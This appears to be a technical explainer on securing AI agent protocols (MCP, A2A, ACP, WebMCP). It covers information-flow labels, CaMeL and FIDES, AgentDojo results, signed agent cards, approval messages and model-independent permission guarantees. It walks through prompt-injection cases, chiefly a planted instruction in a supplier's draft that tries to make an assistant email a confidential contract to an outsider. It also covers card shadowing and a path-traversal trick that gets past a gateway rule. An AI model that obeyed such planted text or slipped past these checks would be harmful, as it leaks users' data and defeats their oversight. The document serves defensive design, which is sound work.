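In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol's Interest Group charter still listed SEP-1913 as a draft, and the group had not decided whether tool results should have annotations at all. The protocol draft's list of changes since revision 2026-07-28 doesn't include data labels.

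### Following labels through a task

Computer scientists call this kind of tracking information-flow control. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it to agents. In one version of their scheme, each piece of data has a source label *s*, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a set *R* of people who may read it. Combining two pieces of data gives the stricter of each:

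(*s*₁, *R*₁) ⊔ (*s*₂, *R*₂) = (the less trusted of *s*₁ and *s*₂, *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂)

The symbol ⊔ denotes the "join" of the two labels. The join takes the intersection of their reader sets because only someone allowed to read both sources should read text derived from both.

Suppose the employee asks the assistant to compare the supplier's draft with a signed contract from a rival supplier, and to email the lawyer a summary:

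| Step | Label on the new data | Label on everything the model has seen |
|---|---|---|
| The employee makes her request | Trusted, anyone | Trusted, anyone |
| `read_file` returns the signed contract | Trusted, {employee, lawyer} | Trusted, {employee, lawyer} |
| `read_file` returns the supplier's draft | Untrusted, {employee, lawyer, supplier} | Untrusted, {employee, lawyer} |

The model now outputs a `send_email` call. The host can't tell which documents influenced the call, so it gives the call and all its arguments the label in the last cell. Ordinary code in the host applies a rule before anything goes to the mail server. The outside address isn't in the reader set, so the host can stop the email without recognizing the attack, even if the model has followed the planted instruction.

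Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules. A consequential call may run only if no untrusted data influenced it, and data may go only to people allowed to read it. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post about adding these ideas to MCP software, has a sample policy for a messaging tool that combines the rules more loosely. The policy allows any message from a trusted context. In an untrusted context, it allows a message if every recipient may read the content, and otherwise leaves the decision to the user.

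Applied to `send_email`, the rules give these results:

| What the model has read | Recipient | Trusted context required | Permitted readers only | Microsoft's sample policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract only | Lawyer | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Contract only | Someone outside the reader set | Runs | Blocked | Runs |
| Contract and supplier's draft | Lawyer | Blocked | Runs | Runs |
| Contract and supplier's draft | Attacker | Blocked | Blocked | Asks |

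Requiring a trusted context doesn't stop a confused model from sending the contract to the wrong person. Checking only the readers lets planted text trigger an unwanted email to the lawyer, although it can't cause the contract to be sent to an outsider. Microsoft's policy allows both risks in exchange for fewer interruptions. A host that enforced both rules would avoid both risks, but it would also block the summary the employee asked for.

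Reader sets can prevent accidents as well as attacks. In an example from Microsoft, Alex asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't authorized to see the figures, has asked about them. Once the agent has read both messages, its reply has the reader set {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send it to Marco on its own.

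In the running example, the mail firm is also a recipient, because its server receives the text of every message. The table assumes that the company accepts this. If it doesn't, the rule must count the firm as a recipient, and the host will block the contract whoever the email is addressed to. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) criticizes MCP on this point because it gives a host no built-in way to represent how sensitive the data it sends to a given server may be.

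### CaMeL and FIDES

To send the lawyer her summary under the strict rules, the host has to keep the supplier's draft away from the model that chooses the tool calls. Willison's Dual LLM pattern is one way to do this. One model plans the work and can use tools. A second, quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools, so a planted instruction can affect its answer but can't make it call a tool.

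CaMeL, which researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, builds on this pattern. The planning model sees the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python before any untrusted data arrives. An interpreter runs the program and calls the quarantined model when it needs to extract information from a document. The interpreter also records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks these records against a policy before each tool call. Willison called CaMeL a promising direction but noted that such designs help developers who build applications around them, not users who combine tools themselves.

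FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model plan one step at a time. When a result has a stricter label than the context, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. For a summary of the supplier's draft, the calls would be:

1. `read_file` opens the draft, and FIDES stores the text as `#read_file_0`.
2. `query_llm` asks the quarantined model to summarize `#read_file_0`, and FIDES stores the summary as `#query_llm_0`.
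3. `send_email` goes to the lawyer's address with `#query_llm_0` as the body.

The planning model never sees the draft, so the decision to send an email and the choice of recipient come from a trusted context. The planted instruction can still distort the summary, for instance by making the quarantined model leave out a price rise. A stricter policy could require the body to be trusted too, but then the assistant couldn't email any summary of an outsider's document.

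This works when the plan doesn't depend on what the document contains. But the employee might ask the assistant to email the lawyer only if the draft raises the price, and then the planning model has to learn something about the draft. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no and record that restriction in the label. A policy may then allow the answer even though it comes from untrusted text, because one bit is too little to hold a planted instruction. The supplier may still be able to influence the answer, however, and each further question reveals another bit.

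The formal guarantee also doesn't cover every kind of leak. Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which covers data moving directly into a tool call but not what an observer can infer from which calls the agent makes. If the assistant writes to the supplier only when a rival's contract is cheaper, the supplier can infer from receiving an email that the rival is cheaper, whatever the email contains. To prevent this, a system would have to forbid almost any visible action after the agent reads something confidential, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

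### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in simulated workspace, travel, banking and Slack applications. They paired each user task with every attacker goal in the same application, using GPT-4o as the model. An ordinary agent carried out the attacker's goal in 152 cases. FIDES with its policy checks switched off did so in 21, about the same as the 20 for a defence in which the model is first asked to discard unneeded tools. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against FIDES or against an ordinary agent under the same policies.

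With the checks on, AgentDojo scored three attacks against FIDES as successful, but the researchers discounted them after inspection. Across the systems they tested, the discounted cases included blocked calls scored as successes, actions the policy allowed, and attacks that only changed some text. The zero therefore means that no attack broke the policy, though an attacker might still have had some influence.

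The labels were also better than a real company's would be, because the researchers knew in advance where the planted text could appear. They marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it.

The checks reduced the share of tasks that the agents completed when nobody was attacking them:

| Application | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
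|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

FIDES completes more tasks than an ordinary agent subject to the checks, but still far fewer than an agent without protection. Travel is an exception because the policies allow many of its tools to run in untrusted contexts, so the checks don't reduce the number of tasks an ordinary agent completes there.

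Part of the loss came from the model, GPT-4o, which often confused variable names or made unnecessary calls that tainted the context. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% with GPT-4o. Both models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

A better model can't recover the rest. In banking and Slack, more than 40% of the tasks depend on data the agent must read first. In many banking tasks, the agent has to open a file and follow the instructions in it, such as paying a bill. The policy blocks these payments because the label records only that the bill came from outside. That doesn't distinguish a bill the user wants to pay from one an attacker planted, so someone has to decide whether the bill is genuine.

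### Labels in MCP software

Microsoft and GitHub have built prototypes that put labels in MCP's `_meta` field. The host sends the context's label with each tool call, and the server returns a label with the result. A shortened request for `send_email` might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "arguments": {
    "to": "lawyer@firm.example",
    "body": "The new draft changes clause 4."
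  },
  "_meta": {
    "com.github.ifc/labels": {
      "$": {
        "integrity": "untrusted",
        "confidentiality": ["employee-17", "lawyer"]
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The `$` means the label applies to the whole call. A server can also label individual fields, so an email's subject line and date could have different labels.

GitHub's MCP server can now return labels if the user's configuration requests them, and GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, has an experimental mode that enforces rules based on them. In one known attack, a stranger uses an issue in a public repository to ask for information from a private one. Once the agent has read both, its context is untrusted and private, and the policy forbids it to post publicly. An agent that reads only public repositories, or only private ones, can continue uninterrupted. The experimental mode covers only some of GitHub's tools and no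 other MCP servers.

Microsoft has published a gateway that adds labels for servers that don't send them. Someone has to write an output schema for each tool and a function that determines the result's label, and write or choose a policy. That is manageable for a company's own file server but a lot of work for an employee who connects twenty servers.

A server can also publish a policy for each of its tools. The sample policy for Microsoft Teams looks up a channel's current members before a message goes out, so it would detect an outsider who joined that morning. The company would have to write its own policy for an untrusted server, such as the mail firm's.

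### Who assigns the labels?

A host can mark everything from the mail server as untrusted without the mail firm's help, but it can't tell which files in the company's store are confidential and which are as harmless as a canteen menu. The file server has access permissions that it could turn into reader sets. Without those, the host has to treat every file as meant for the employee alone, so it will prompt her about every attachment.

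As with tool annotations, a host can accept a stricter label from anyone but needs a reason to believe a looser one. gyorgy observes that SEP-1913 doesn't solve this problem, because the server still declares the labels. Planted text could get through if a server falsely labels it "trusted". A false "confidential" label leaks nothing, but it can keep the assistant from finishing its task. For example, if the mail server marks a result as readable by nobody, the intersection with any other reader set is empty, and the assistant needs approval to send anything derived from that context.

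Honest servers can get labels wrong too. GitHub's server marks files and issues from private repositories as private and trusted. If the company's file server followed the same convention, it would mark the supplier's draft as trusted because the draft is in a private store. Microsoft's sample policy lets an agent with a trusted context send anything to anyone, so the planted instruction would succeed. Microsoft also suggests inferring labels from tool annotations and marking results from open-world tools as untrusted. The draft would still be marked as trusted, because `read_file` is accurately annotated as closed-world.

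The file server would have to label each document by its author. It might mark a file as untrusted if anyone outside the company wrote or edited it, and apply the same mark to any file that an employee copies its text into. Few document stores record this much history, so it is safer to treat all stored documents as untrusted by default, although this blocks more tool calls.

### When can a label be lifted?

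If labels only become stricter, a long session eventually becomes useless. After the assistant has read the signed contract, even a lunch invitation has the contract's reader set, and the host will flag sending it to a colleague outside that set. Starting a new session for each task avoids much of this if the tasks don't need to share data.

Another approach is to estimate which data influenced an output. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that finds the messages that influenced a response and has the model rewrite it using only those messages. The lunch invitation would then depend only on the employee's request. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) defines a label that includes a confidence score between 0 and 1. The label passes from one piece of data to another when the first causally contributes to the second. A host that ignores low scores will object to fewer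 harmless emails, but it will miss a leak if the leak's score is wrongly low. Rewriting the response from selected messages is safer because the model can't copy text it no longer has.

Sometimes the user wants to share restricted data. If the employee tells the assistant to send the contract to a new adviser, her instruction is a good reason to add the adviser to the reader set. But a planted instruction could produce the same request. Microsoft's sample policy therefore lifts the restriction automatically only in a trusted context, a principle researchers call robust declassification. Otherwise it asks the user and lists who would gain access, which is easier to judge than a bare `send_email` prompt. The host shouldn't rely on the model's report that a document is harmless when deciding whether to lift a label, since an instruction in the document may have produced that report.

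Labels can also disappear by accident. If the assistant saves its comparison of the two suppliers as a new file, the file server has to store the label with it. Otherwise, a later session could open the file without the contract's restrictions and email it to anyone. Labels can also be lost between agents. *Agentic AI Defense* (2026), which describes a tracking layer for MCP, reports a test in which one agent passed an untrusted instruction to another. When the message went through the layer, it kept its label and the layer blocked the second agent's critical call, but the protection didn't apply when the first agent paraphrased the instruction over a channel outside the layer.

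## What do other agent protocols specify?

MCP connects an AI application to tools. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent delegate work to another, the Agent Client Protocol (ACP) connects a code editor to a coding agent, and WebMCP lets a web page offer tools to an agent in the user's browser. The last three protocols each include a way to ask the user for approval, but none requires its use.

### Agent2Agent: cards and skills

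*A2ABreak* (2026) reports that Google introduced A2A in April 2025. The foundation that governs MCP now governs A2A too. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) dates the current version, 1.0, to about March 2026.

A client agent finds a remote agent through its Agent Card, a JSON file that the remote agent's operator publishes at a standard web address. Suppose an outside records firm runs an agent that tidies document stores. Its card could be this short:

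```json
{
  "name": "Records Agent",
  "description": "Keeps document stores tidy",
  "version": "2.1.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [{
    "url": "https://records.example/a2a",
    "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
    "protocolVersion": "1.0"
  }],
  "capabilities": {},
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "skills": [{
    "id": "tidy",
    "name": "Tidy a folder",
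    "description": "Removes outdated drafts",
    "tags": ["documents"]
  }]
}
```

The example card contains the eight fields that specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists as required. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) counts 14 fields in total. The optional fields include signatures and `securitySchemes` (the login methods the agent accepts), so this card is valid even though it has neither.

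An A2A skill is much vaguer than an MCP tool. An MCP tool such as `delete_file` has a schema for its arguments and can be labeled destructive. A skill described as "Removes outdated drafts" doesn't specify which drafts the agent would choose or whether it would erase them or move them to a bin. Ghumare points out that A2A gives skills no formal meaning, so a developer has to match tasks to agents with a model or a hand-written table.

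The security schemes are more precise. For example, an API-key scheme specifies whether the caller puts the key in a header, a cookie or the web address, according to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*. The assistant can use this to log in to the records agent, but the scheme doesn't specify what that agent will do with its own access to the files.

### What a card signature proves

An operator can sign its card. The `signatures` field appeared in version 0.3, in July 2025, and version 1.0 fixed the exact method:

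1. The operator writes the card in the canonical form defined by RFC 8785.
2. The operator signs that text and adds the signature to the card. The signature's header gives the name of the key and can give an address for the public keys.
3. The client fetches the public key, rebuilds the canonical text and checks the signature against it.

A2A recommends that clients verify signatures on agent cards where they exist, but an unsigned card still conforms to the specification, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes.

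Ghumare describes an attack called shadowing, in which someone copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address where clients send their work. A client can detect the change by checking the signature if it already knows the key that signed the original card. A client that accepts any valid signature is not protected, because the attacker can sign the copy with his own key and link to his own key list. A company that runs a client therefore needs its own record of which keys belong to organizations it is willing to use.

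As with signed tool definitions, the signature doesn't make the contents true. This matters more for A2A because much of a card is free text that the client's model may read. If the records firm plants an instruction in a skill's description, signing the card doesn't remove it.

### When the other side is an agent

The A2A specification describes agents as "potentially opaque" and is designed to let them work together without access to each other's internals. In the MCP example, the host sees a call to `delete_file` with a path. With A2A, the assistant might send the records agent the sentence "Clear out the old drafts of the supplier contract." The records agent's model then decides which files count as old drafts and uses tools that the assistant's host can't see.

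The host can still hold that sentence until the employee approves it, but she would be approving only a goal. She would learn which files the agent chose only if it asked her first or reported afterwards. The host also can't remove a dangerous tool from the records agent's list. Testing the assistant's model for resistance to planted instructions leaves the records agent's model untested, and the records firm can replace that model without telling anyone.

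The records agent might also pass part of the job to a third agent. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes between checking that the current request comes from an authenticated agent and checking that the authority inherited from the original user covers it. Even if every agent in the chain logs in correctly to the next, one of them could still delete something the employee never asked anyone to delete. Based on its experiments, the paper recommends that agents be able to verify where a delegation began, and that each step explicitly narrow the authority it passes on.

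*Law at the Speed of AI* observes that A2A standardizes the exchange but not the legal relationship between the organizations. If the records agent deletes a signed contract, the protocol provides no basis for deciding who is liable.

### Pausing a task

The records agent can pause to ask a question. A2A represents a job as a task, which ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected. Before then, the agent can move it to `TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED` if it needs information, or to `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` if it needs a credential or someone's approval. *A2ABreak* notes that these interruptions can repeat without limit.

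Suppose the agent has found three drafts and wants permission to delete them:

1. It changes the task's state to `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` and explains what it needs in the status message.
2. The assistant can ask the employee, negotiate or refuse. An agent that is itself working for another agent can put its own task in the same state and pass the request up.
3. If the request is for a credential, the employee should supply it through a separate channel that the records agent controls. Otherwise, every agent in the chain could read it.
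4. The records agent continues with the task.

The change of state grants no permission by itself, and the records agent must not assume that a credential from one interruption covers later messages in the same task. According to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), the specification explicitly leaves undefined what a permission covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it. This gap is real, although AGNTCY promotes its own identity software as a way to fill it. If the employee answers "yes" to deleting three drafts, the two companies need their own rule for whether that includes a fourth draft found a minute later.

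In a long chain, each agent may use a model to reword the explanation before passing it up, so "delete three files from the contracts folder" could reach the employee as "finish tidying".

### Agent Client Protocol: the agent asks the editor

In ACP, the "client" is the code editor. The coding agent works with the model and executes its tool calls, while the editor handles the user interface. An MCP host does both, so it can hold a tool call and ask the user about it internally. ACP has to define a message between the agent and the editor for this.

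Agent Client Protocol's *Tool Calls*, the undated documentation for protocol version 1, specifies that the agent SHOULD report each tool call to the editor. The report has a title and may have a kind, such as `read`, `edit`, `delete` or `execute`. The `delete` kind resembles MCP's destructive label, but it describes a single call, and its stated purpose is to help the editor choose an icon and display progress.

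Before running the call, the agent MAY ask for permission:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 5,
  "method": "session/request_permission",
  "params": {
    "sessionId": "sess_01",
    "toolCall": {
      "toolCallId": "call_001",
      "title": "Delete draft-3.docx",
      "kind": "delete",
      "rawInput": { "path": "/contracts/draft-3.docx" }
    },
    "options": [
      { "optionId": "yes", "name": "Allow once", "kind": "allow_once" },
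      { "optionId": "no", "name": "Reject", "kind": "reject_once" }
    ]
  }
}
```

The only required detail of a tool call is its ID. An agent can omit `rawInput`, which may leave the user with only a title supplied by the agent to judge the call by.

The agent also chooses which answers to offer. ACP defines four kinds: allow once, allow always, reject once and reject always. A feature request on the Cursor editor's forum, *ACP: add reject_always permission option*, reports that Cursor's agent leaves out "reject always". Users can permanently allow a tool with one click, but they have to reject an unwanted tool every time.

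The editor's reply contains the ID of the chosen option but not who chose it. Editors MAY answer automatically according to the user's settings. Rivet's *Approvals* describes agentOS, a product whose default policy allows every request. An agent connected to agentOS can follow the protocol and ask before each deletion, and have every request approved without a person seeing it.

In a GitHub discussion, *Proposal: Make permission checks required for file writes and terminal execution*, people who had analysed the protocol's security argued for a stricter rule. Text from an MCP server can pass through the agent's context and influence what it writes or runs, and a compulsory permission check would give the user another chance to stop the attack. The reply was that permission checks are each agent's responsibility, since agents often have their own permission systems. That is a fair reason not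 to impose one design, but it means the editor can't guarantee that every agent will ask the user for permission.

The Agent Client Protocol's text for version 2 keeps the word MAY. It gives the permission request its own title, description and subject, so the wording of the question no longer has to describe the tool call as well. The proposal behind the change recommends that editors that use the protocol and can't interpret the subject show a generic prompt or decline according to policy.

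### WebMCP: the page offers, the browser mediates

WebMCP is the least settled of the three. A community group at W3C, a web standards body, publishes it as a draft outside W3C's standards track. MCP Playground's *WebMCP in 2026* (2026) dates the draft to 26 August 2026. Google has been running a public trial since version 149 of Chrome, but Web Platform DX's *document.modelContext* records a negative position from at least one browser vendor. W3C's reviews of the design's architecture, privacy and security were still unfinished on 20 August, according to W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026).

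If the company's document store has a website, its developer can register a deletion tool there in JavaScript:

```js
document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "delete_file",
  description: "Delete a file from the company store",
  inputSchema: {
    type: "object",
    properties: { path: { type: "string" } },
    required: ["path"]
  },
  annotations: { readOnlyHint: false, consequentialHint: true },
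  execute: async ({ path }) => deleteFromStore(path)
});
```

The available annotations grew during 2026. In April, the Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* draft had only `readOnlyHint`. By September, Chrome for Developers (2026) was recommending three:

| Hint | What it means if true | Nearest MCP hint |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | `readOnlyHint` |
| `untrustedContentHint` | The output contains data that the tool's author doesn't trust | `openWorldHint` |
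| `consequentialHint` | The action is significant or can't be reversed | `destructiveHint` |

Two of these cover properties that MCP's hints don't. If set accurately, `consequentialHint` would be true for `send_email`, and the company could set `untrustedContentHint` on `read_file` because of the drafts from outsiders.

However, WebMCP's default for untrusted content is less cautious than Model Context Protocol's. A May draft from the Web Machine Learning Community Group sets `untrustedContentHint` to false if the developer leaves it out, so an agent can't tell whether the developer chose that value or forgot to set it. Chrome for Developers partly compensates for this by giving agent developers an example system instruction that treats all WebMCP output as untrusted, whether or not it is labeled. The protection still depends on whether the agent's model follows the instruction.

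Under the same advice, agents should assume that a tool changes something unless its description or `readOnlyHint` clearly indicates otherwise. That is reasonable for the company's own site, but a malicious site can put false information in both. One of Chrome's sample extensions always trusts the annotations to demonstrate their effect, as Chrome for Developers acknowledges, so it would be a poor template for a real agent.

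A tool can also request input from the user while it runs. The draft's method for this, `requestUserInteraction`, lets the page show its own confirmation dialog and wait for the result. The April and May drafts had only the word "TODO" where the browser's steps should be. In June, *Replace requestUserInteraction with requestUserInput* (bwalderman, 2026) proposed a substitute with three modes, including one that keeps the dialog in the page and one that collects answers through a structured form, much as MCP elicitation does.

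A confirmation dialog in the page helps an honest site avoid mistakes, though an agent that can click buttons might confirm the action itself. The dialog can't protect the user from a dishonest site, which could skip it and report that the user had agreed. According to the documentation for agent-browser, a tool for controlling browsers, agents should therefore not accept a page's claim that the user consented, and the host should handle confirmation.

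### What the browser enforces

The browser knows which site a page came from because it loaded the page itself. The mail firm can give its tool any name, but it can't make the browser treat `mail.example` as the company's own site. The browser also enforces several rules about who can offer and use tools:

- Only pages loaded over a secure connection can register them.
- A frame from another site can't register any unless the page that contains it gives permission.
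- Scripts from another site can't see a tool unless its developer has listed that site.

These rules hold whatever the model outputs, but they restrict pages, and the browser's own agent can see more than a page can. In the May draft's example procedure, the browser collects the tools from a page and all the frames inside it and passes them to the agent. If the company's site contained a permitted frame from the mail firm, the agent would have both `read_file` and `send_email`, and data could leak between them.

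Browser makers have to decide how to handle that. Under the draft, they are expected to pass each tool's origin to the agent, but the draft's security and privacy section had a heading but no text in May. Google describes two protections for Chrome's own agent, which another browser could leave out and still implement WebMCP: a limit on which sites the agent can interact with during a task, and a second model that checks the agent's actions without seeing untrusted content.

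WebMCP also has no equivalent of a narrowly scoped access token. The tool runs inside the page and can use the employee's existing login. If she can delete every file through the website, so can `delete_file`, unless the site's own server sets a tighter limit.

### The four protocols compared

| | MCP (2026-07-28) | A2A (1.0) | ACP (version 1) | WebMCP (2026 draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is declared? | Tools, argument schemas and four behavioural hints | Skills in free text, and login methods | Each call's title and kind, as it happens | Tools, argument schemas and three hints |
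| Who can check it? | The host can check schemas; checking effects takes a review or test of the server | The client can check a signature, but not what a skill does | The editor can check only what passes through it | The browser can check the site, but the hints are the site's own |
| Is approval a protocol message? | The host's prompt isn't; a server's question is | Yes, as a task state | Yes, `session/request_permission` | The page can ask; the steps were undefined in May |
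| Is it mandatory? | No | No | No; the editor may also answer automatically | No |
| How is identity established? | Web address for a remote server; OAuth, if used, for the user and client | Web address and optional card signature; declared login method for the caller | The user chooses the agent; the permission messages carry no proof of identity | The page's origin, and the user's login to the site |

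### One deletion in each protocol

Suppose the employee asks the model to delete the old draft, and it picks the signed contract by mistake. The practical difference is whether a program other than the one deleting the file can show her the wrong file path before the contract is deleted.

With MCP, the host has the `delete_file` call and its arguments before the file server does, so it can show the user the path `/contracts/signed.docx` in a prompt without relying on the server.

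With WebMCP, the browser or its agent can similarly hold the call and show her the path and the site, even if the page has no confirmation dialog. Rejecting the call saves the contract unless the page is malicious, in which case the page could have deleted it without waiting for a call, because its script already has her login.

In ACP, the coding agent decides whether to ask for permission. If it uses the editor's functions for reading and writing files, the editor can refuse a change itself. But the agent can also delete the contract with its own tools, without sending `session/request_permission`. The editor may show "Deleting signed.docx", but the file may be gone by the time the employee reads the message.

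With A2A, even a carefully designed host can't show the file path, because the records agent picks the wrong file after the host has sent the request. Naming `/contracts/draft-3.docx` in the message would make the employee's intention clearer, but the agent could still call its tools on another file. The company can protect the contract by giving the records agent an account that can delete files only in a drafts folder.

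## Which guarantees hold whichever model is connected?

If an account can delete files only in a drafts folder, no model using it can delete a signed contract stored elsewhere, even a model that follows every planted instruction it reads. Training can make a model less likely to delete the contract, but that protection may disappear when the company changes models or an attacker rewords the instruction.

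To define the stronger kind of protection, let σ be a sequence of calls that a model could request, *E*(σ) the effects of those calls on files, databases and the outside world, and *P* the set of effects the company permits. A model-independent guarantee has this form:

for every σ, *E*(σ) ⊆ *P*, provided that the components in *A* work correctly

*A* is a list of named components, such as the storage system and the operating system it runs on. The model isn't on the list, so the company can replace it without checking the guarantee again. A tendency to refuse has a weaker form:

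Pr(*E*(σ) ⊄ *P*) ≤ ε, for model *m* and inputs drawn from *D*

A new model changes *m*, and an attacker who tries new wording changes *D*. Even if neither changes, the risk grows with repeated attempts. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

An ordinary test may not show whether the server would block a forbidden action or the model just never attempted it. In the injection experiment by Yao and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never tried to delete the second note, but the server that had only a label would have carried out the deletion. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) also found that a live model may never act on a given injection. To test enforcement, a tester should send the forbidden calls directly, without a model.

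The guarantee is only as good as *P*, because if the company permits too much, harmful calls stay within the limits. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the assistant gets any work done, since an assistant with no tools would satisfy it.

### Anderson's three conditions

Computer scientists faced a similar problem long before language models. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share computers, but a legitimate user could write and run any program. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed controlling what such programs could access without assuming they were well behaved.

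The central idea is a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. The list can take the form of a matrix. If the company kept drafts and signed contracts in separate folders, its matrix might be:

| | `/drafts` | `/contracts` |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | Read, write, delete | Read, write, delete |
| Assistant | Read, write, delete | Read |

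Anderson set three conditions for the component that does the checking:

- Every request has to pass through it.
- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson's example of a failure was a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but the operating system suspended that check while it did work on the program's behalf, so some requests went unchecked. Counting the operating system as part of the checking mechanism didn't help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to verify. Testers had also broken into it several times.

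Anderson doubted that break-in tests could prove a system safe. If testers fail to get in, the system's security remains unknown. The same applies to a model that resists every planted instruction in a test.

### Where to put the check

A host's approval step would meet the first condition if it held every call for approval, but hosts allow exceptions. VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes an "Allow all" level that runs every tool without asking, and an "Assisted permissions" level in which a language model evaluates each call. In sessions that use GitHub Copilot, the software may also approve a read-only or sandboxed terminal command before checking the user's rules, so a rule requiring approval may have no effect. The documentation calls automatic approval of terminal commands "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary".

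An agent that can run commands on the host's computer may also be able to tamper with the host's settings. Even a perfect approval step guarantees only that nothing runs without approval, so the permitted set *P* includes every mistake the employee might approve.

A gateway on a separate machine is harder to tamper with, and a rule that refuses `delete_file` takes only a few lines of code. But calls to local servers don't pass through the gateway, and neither do calls that the host sends directly to a remote server. The company can block those direct calls with a firewall that lets only the gateway reach remote servers.

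Rules about a call's arguments are harder to get right. In revision 2026-07-28 of the Model Context Protocol, a server can mark a parameter with `x-mcp-header`, and clients then copy its value into an HTTP header for the gateway to read. Suppose the gateway allows deletions only if the path starts with `/drafts/`. The model could ask to delete `/drafts/../contracts/signed.docx`. This path would pass the check, but `..` means "go up one folder", so it would lead to the signed contract. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* therefore argues that a security check must examine the caller, the operation that would run, and the resource the request resolves to.

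The storage system behind the file server works out the real path before it opens or deletes anything. It also receives every request for its files, whichever host or gateway the request came through.

| Condition | Host's approval step | Gateway | Storage system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request passes through it | Only without "allow all" and other exceptions | Only if the company closes other routes | Yes, for its own files |
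| Nobody can tamper with it | Doubtful if the agent can run commands on the same computer | Yes, if the agent has no access to its machine | Yes, if the server's account can't change permissions |
| People can verify it completely | Unlikely in a large application | Possible for simple rules | Unlikely, because the whole system is large |

The storage system is usually the best of the three places, although it fails Anderson's last condition. Its permission check may be simple, but a fault elsewhere in the system could bypass it, so the company would be relying on well-tested software rather than a proof. The company also has to give the file server a restricted account. If the server logs in with full rights on behalf of every employee, the storage system will delete whatever the server requests.

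### A label that becomes a fact

Suppose the company keeps its orders in a PostgreSQL database and connects the assistant through a server that offers `execute_sql`. An administrator creates a new account for that server:

```sql
CREATE ROLE assistant_reader LOGIN;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA sales TO assistant_reader;
GRANT SELECT ON sales.orders TO assistant_reader;
```

The account may use SELECT, the SQL command for reading, on one table. The model can still write any query it likes, with these results:

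| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Count last month's orders | Runs |
| Delete one order | The database refuses |
| Delete the whole table | The database refuses |
| Read the salaries table | The database refuses |
| List every customer's name and address from the orders table | Runs |
| Run a query that slows the database for an hour | Runs, unless the administrator sets a time limit |

Every deletion fails, whatever the model outputs and however careless or dishonest the server's developer is. If the tool does nothing except query this database, `readOnlyHint: true` is now accurate. The company knows this from the permissions its own administrator set, not from the server's label. A dishonest developer's server could still change something outside the database, so the permissions alone don't guarantee that the label is true.

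The guarantee holds only if the database checks permissions correctly, the server has no second account with more rights, and the account has no indirect way to write. PostgreSQL lets developers create functions that run with their owner's rights, so a SELECT that calls one could delete an order. The administrator therefore has to check which functions the account can call.

A weaker precaution is to leave the account's write permissions in place and make its sessions read-only by default. This fails the tampering condition because the model could write a command that turns the read-only setting off.

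The read-only account also doesn't stop the assistant from reading the customers' addresses and putting them in an email. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* found the same limit in permissions granted call by call, which can't check whether an ordinary argument sent to an authorized recipient contains sensitive content. The administrator can reduce the risk by giving the account a view of the table without names and addresses. If the assistant needs those details, the company has to control where they go, for example by tracking labels on the data.

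### Sandboxes and permission manifests

A local server normally runs with all the rights of the user who started it, so it can reach that user's other files and the internet. A sandbox restricts the server even when the model hasn't called a tool.

Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025), in *AgentBound*, combine a sandbox with a permission manifest, a list of the kinds of access a server needs, similar to the one in an Android app. For a freelancer's local file server, it works like this:

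1. The developer includes a manifest that requests `mcp.ac.filesystem.read`.
2. When the freelancer first starts the server, she chooses the folder it may read.
3. AgentBound starts the server in a container, an isolated environment, and gives it read-only access to the original folder.
4. If the server tries to change a file, open another folder or contact an outside address, the container or its firewall blocks the attempt.

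The same developer writes the manifest and the tool's annotations, but false information has a different effect in each. A host may skip a useful check if a tool is falsely labeled read-only, whereas a server can't use the network if its manifest leaves out network access. The developer can still request more access than the server needs, but the user has to agree to it.

Bühler and colleagues used language models to write manifests for 296 popular servers. Of these, 83.1% requested outgoing network access and 74.1% requested permission to read files, so at least 57.2% requested both. A server with both permissions can send any file it may read to any address it may contact.

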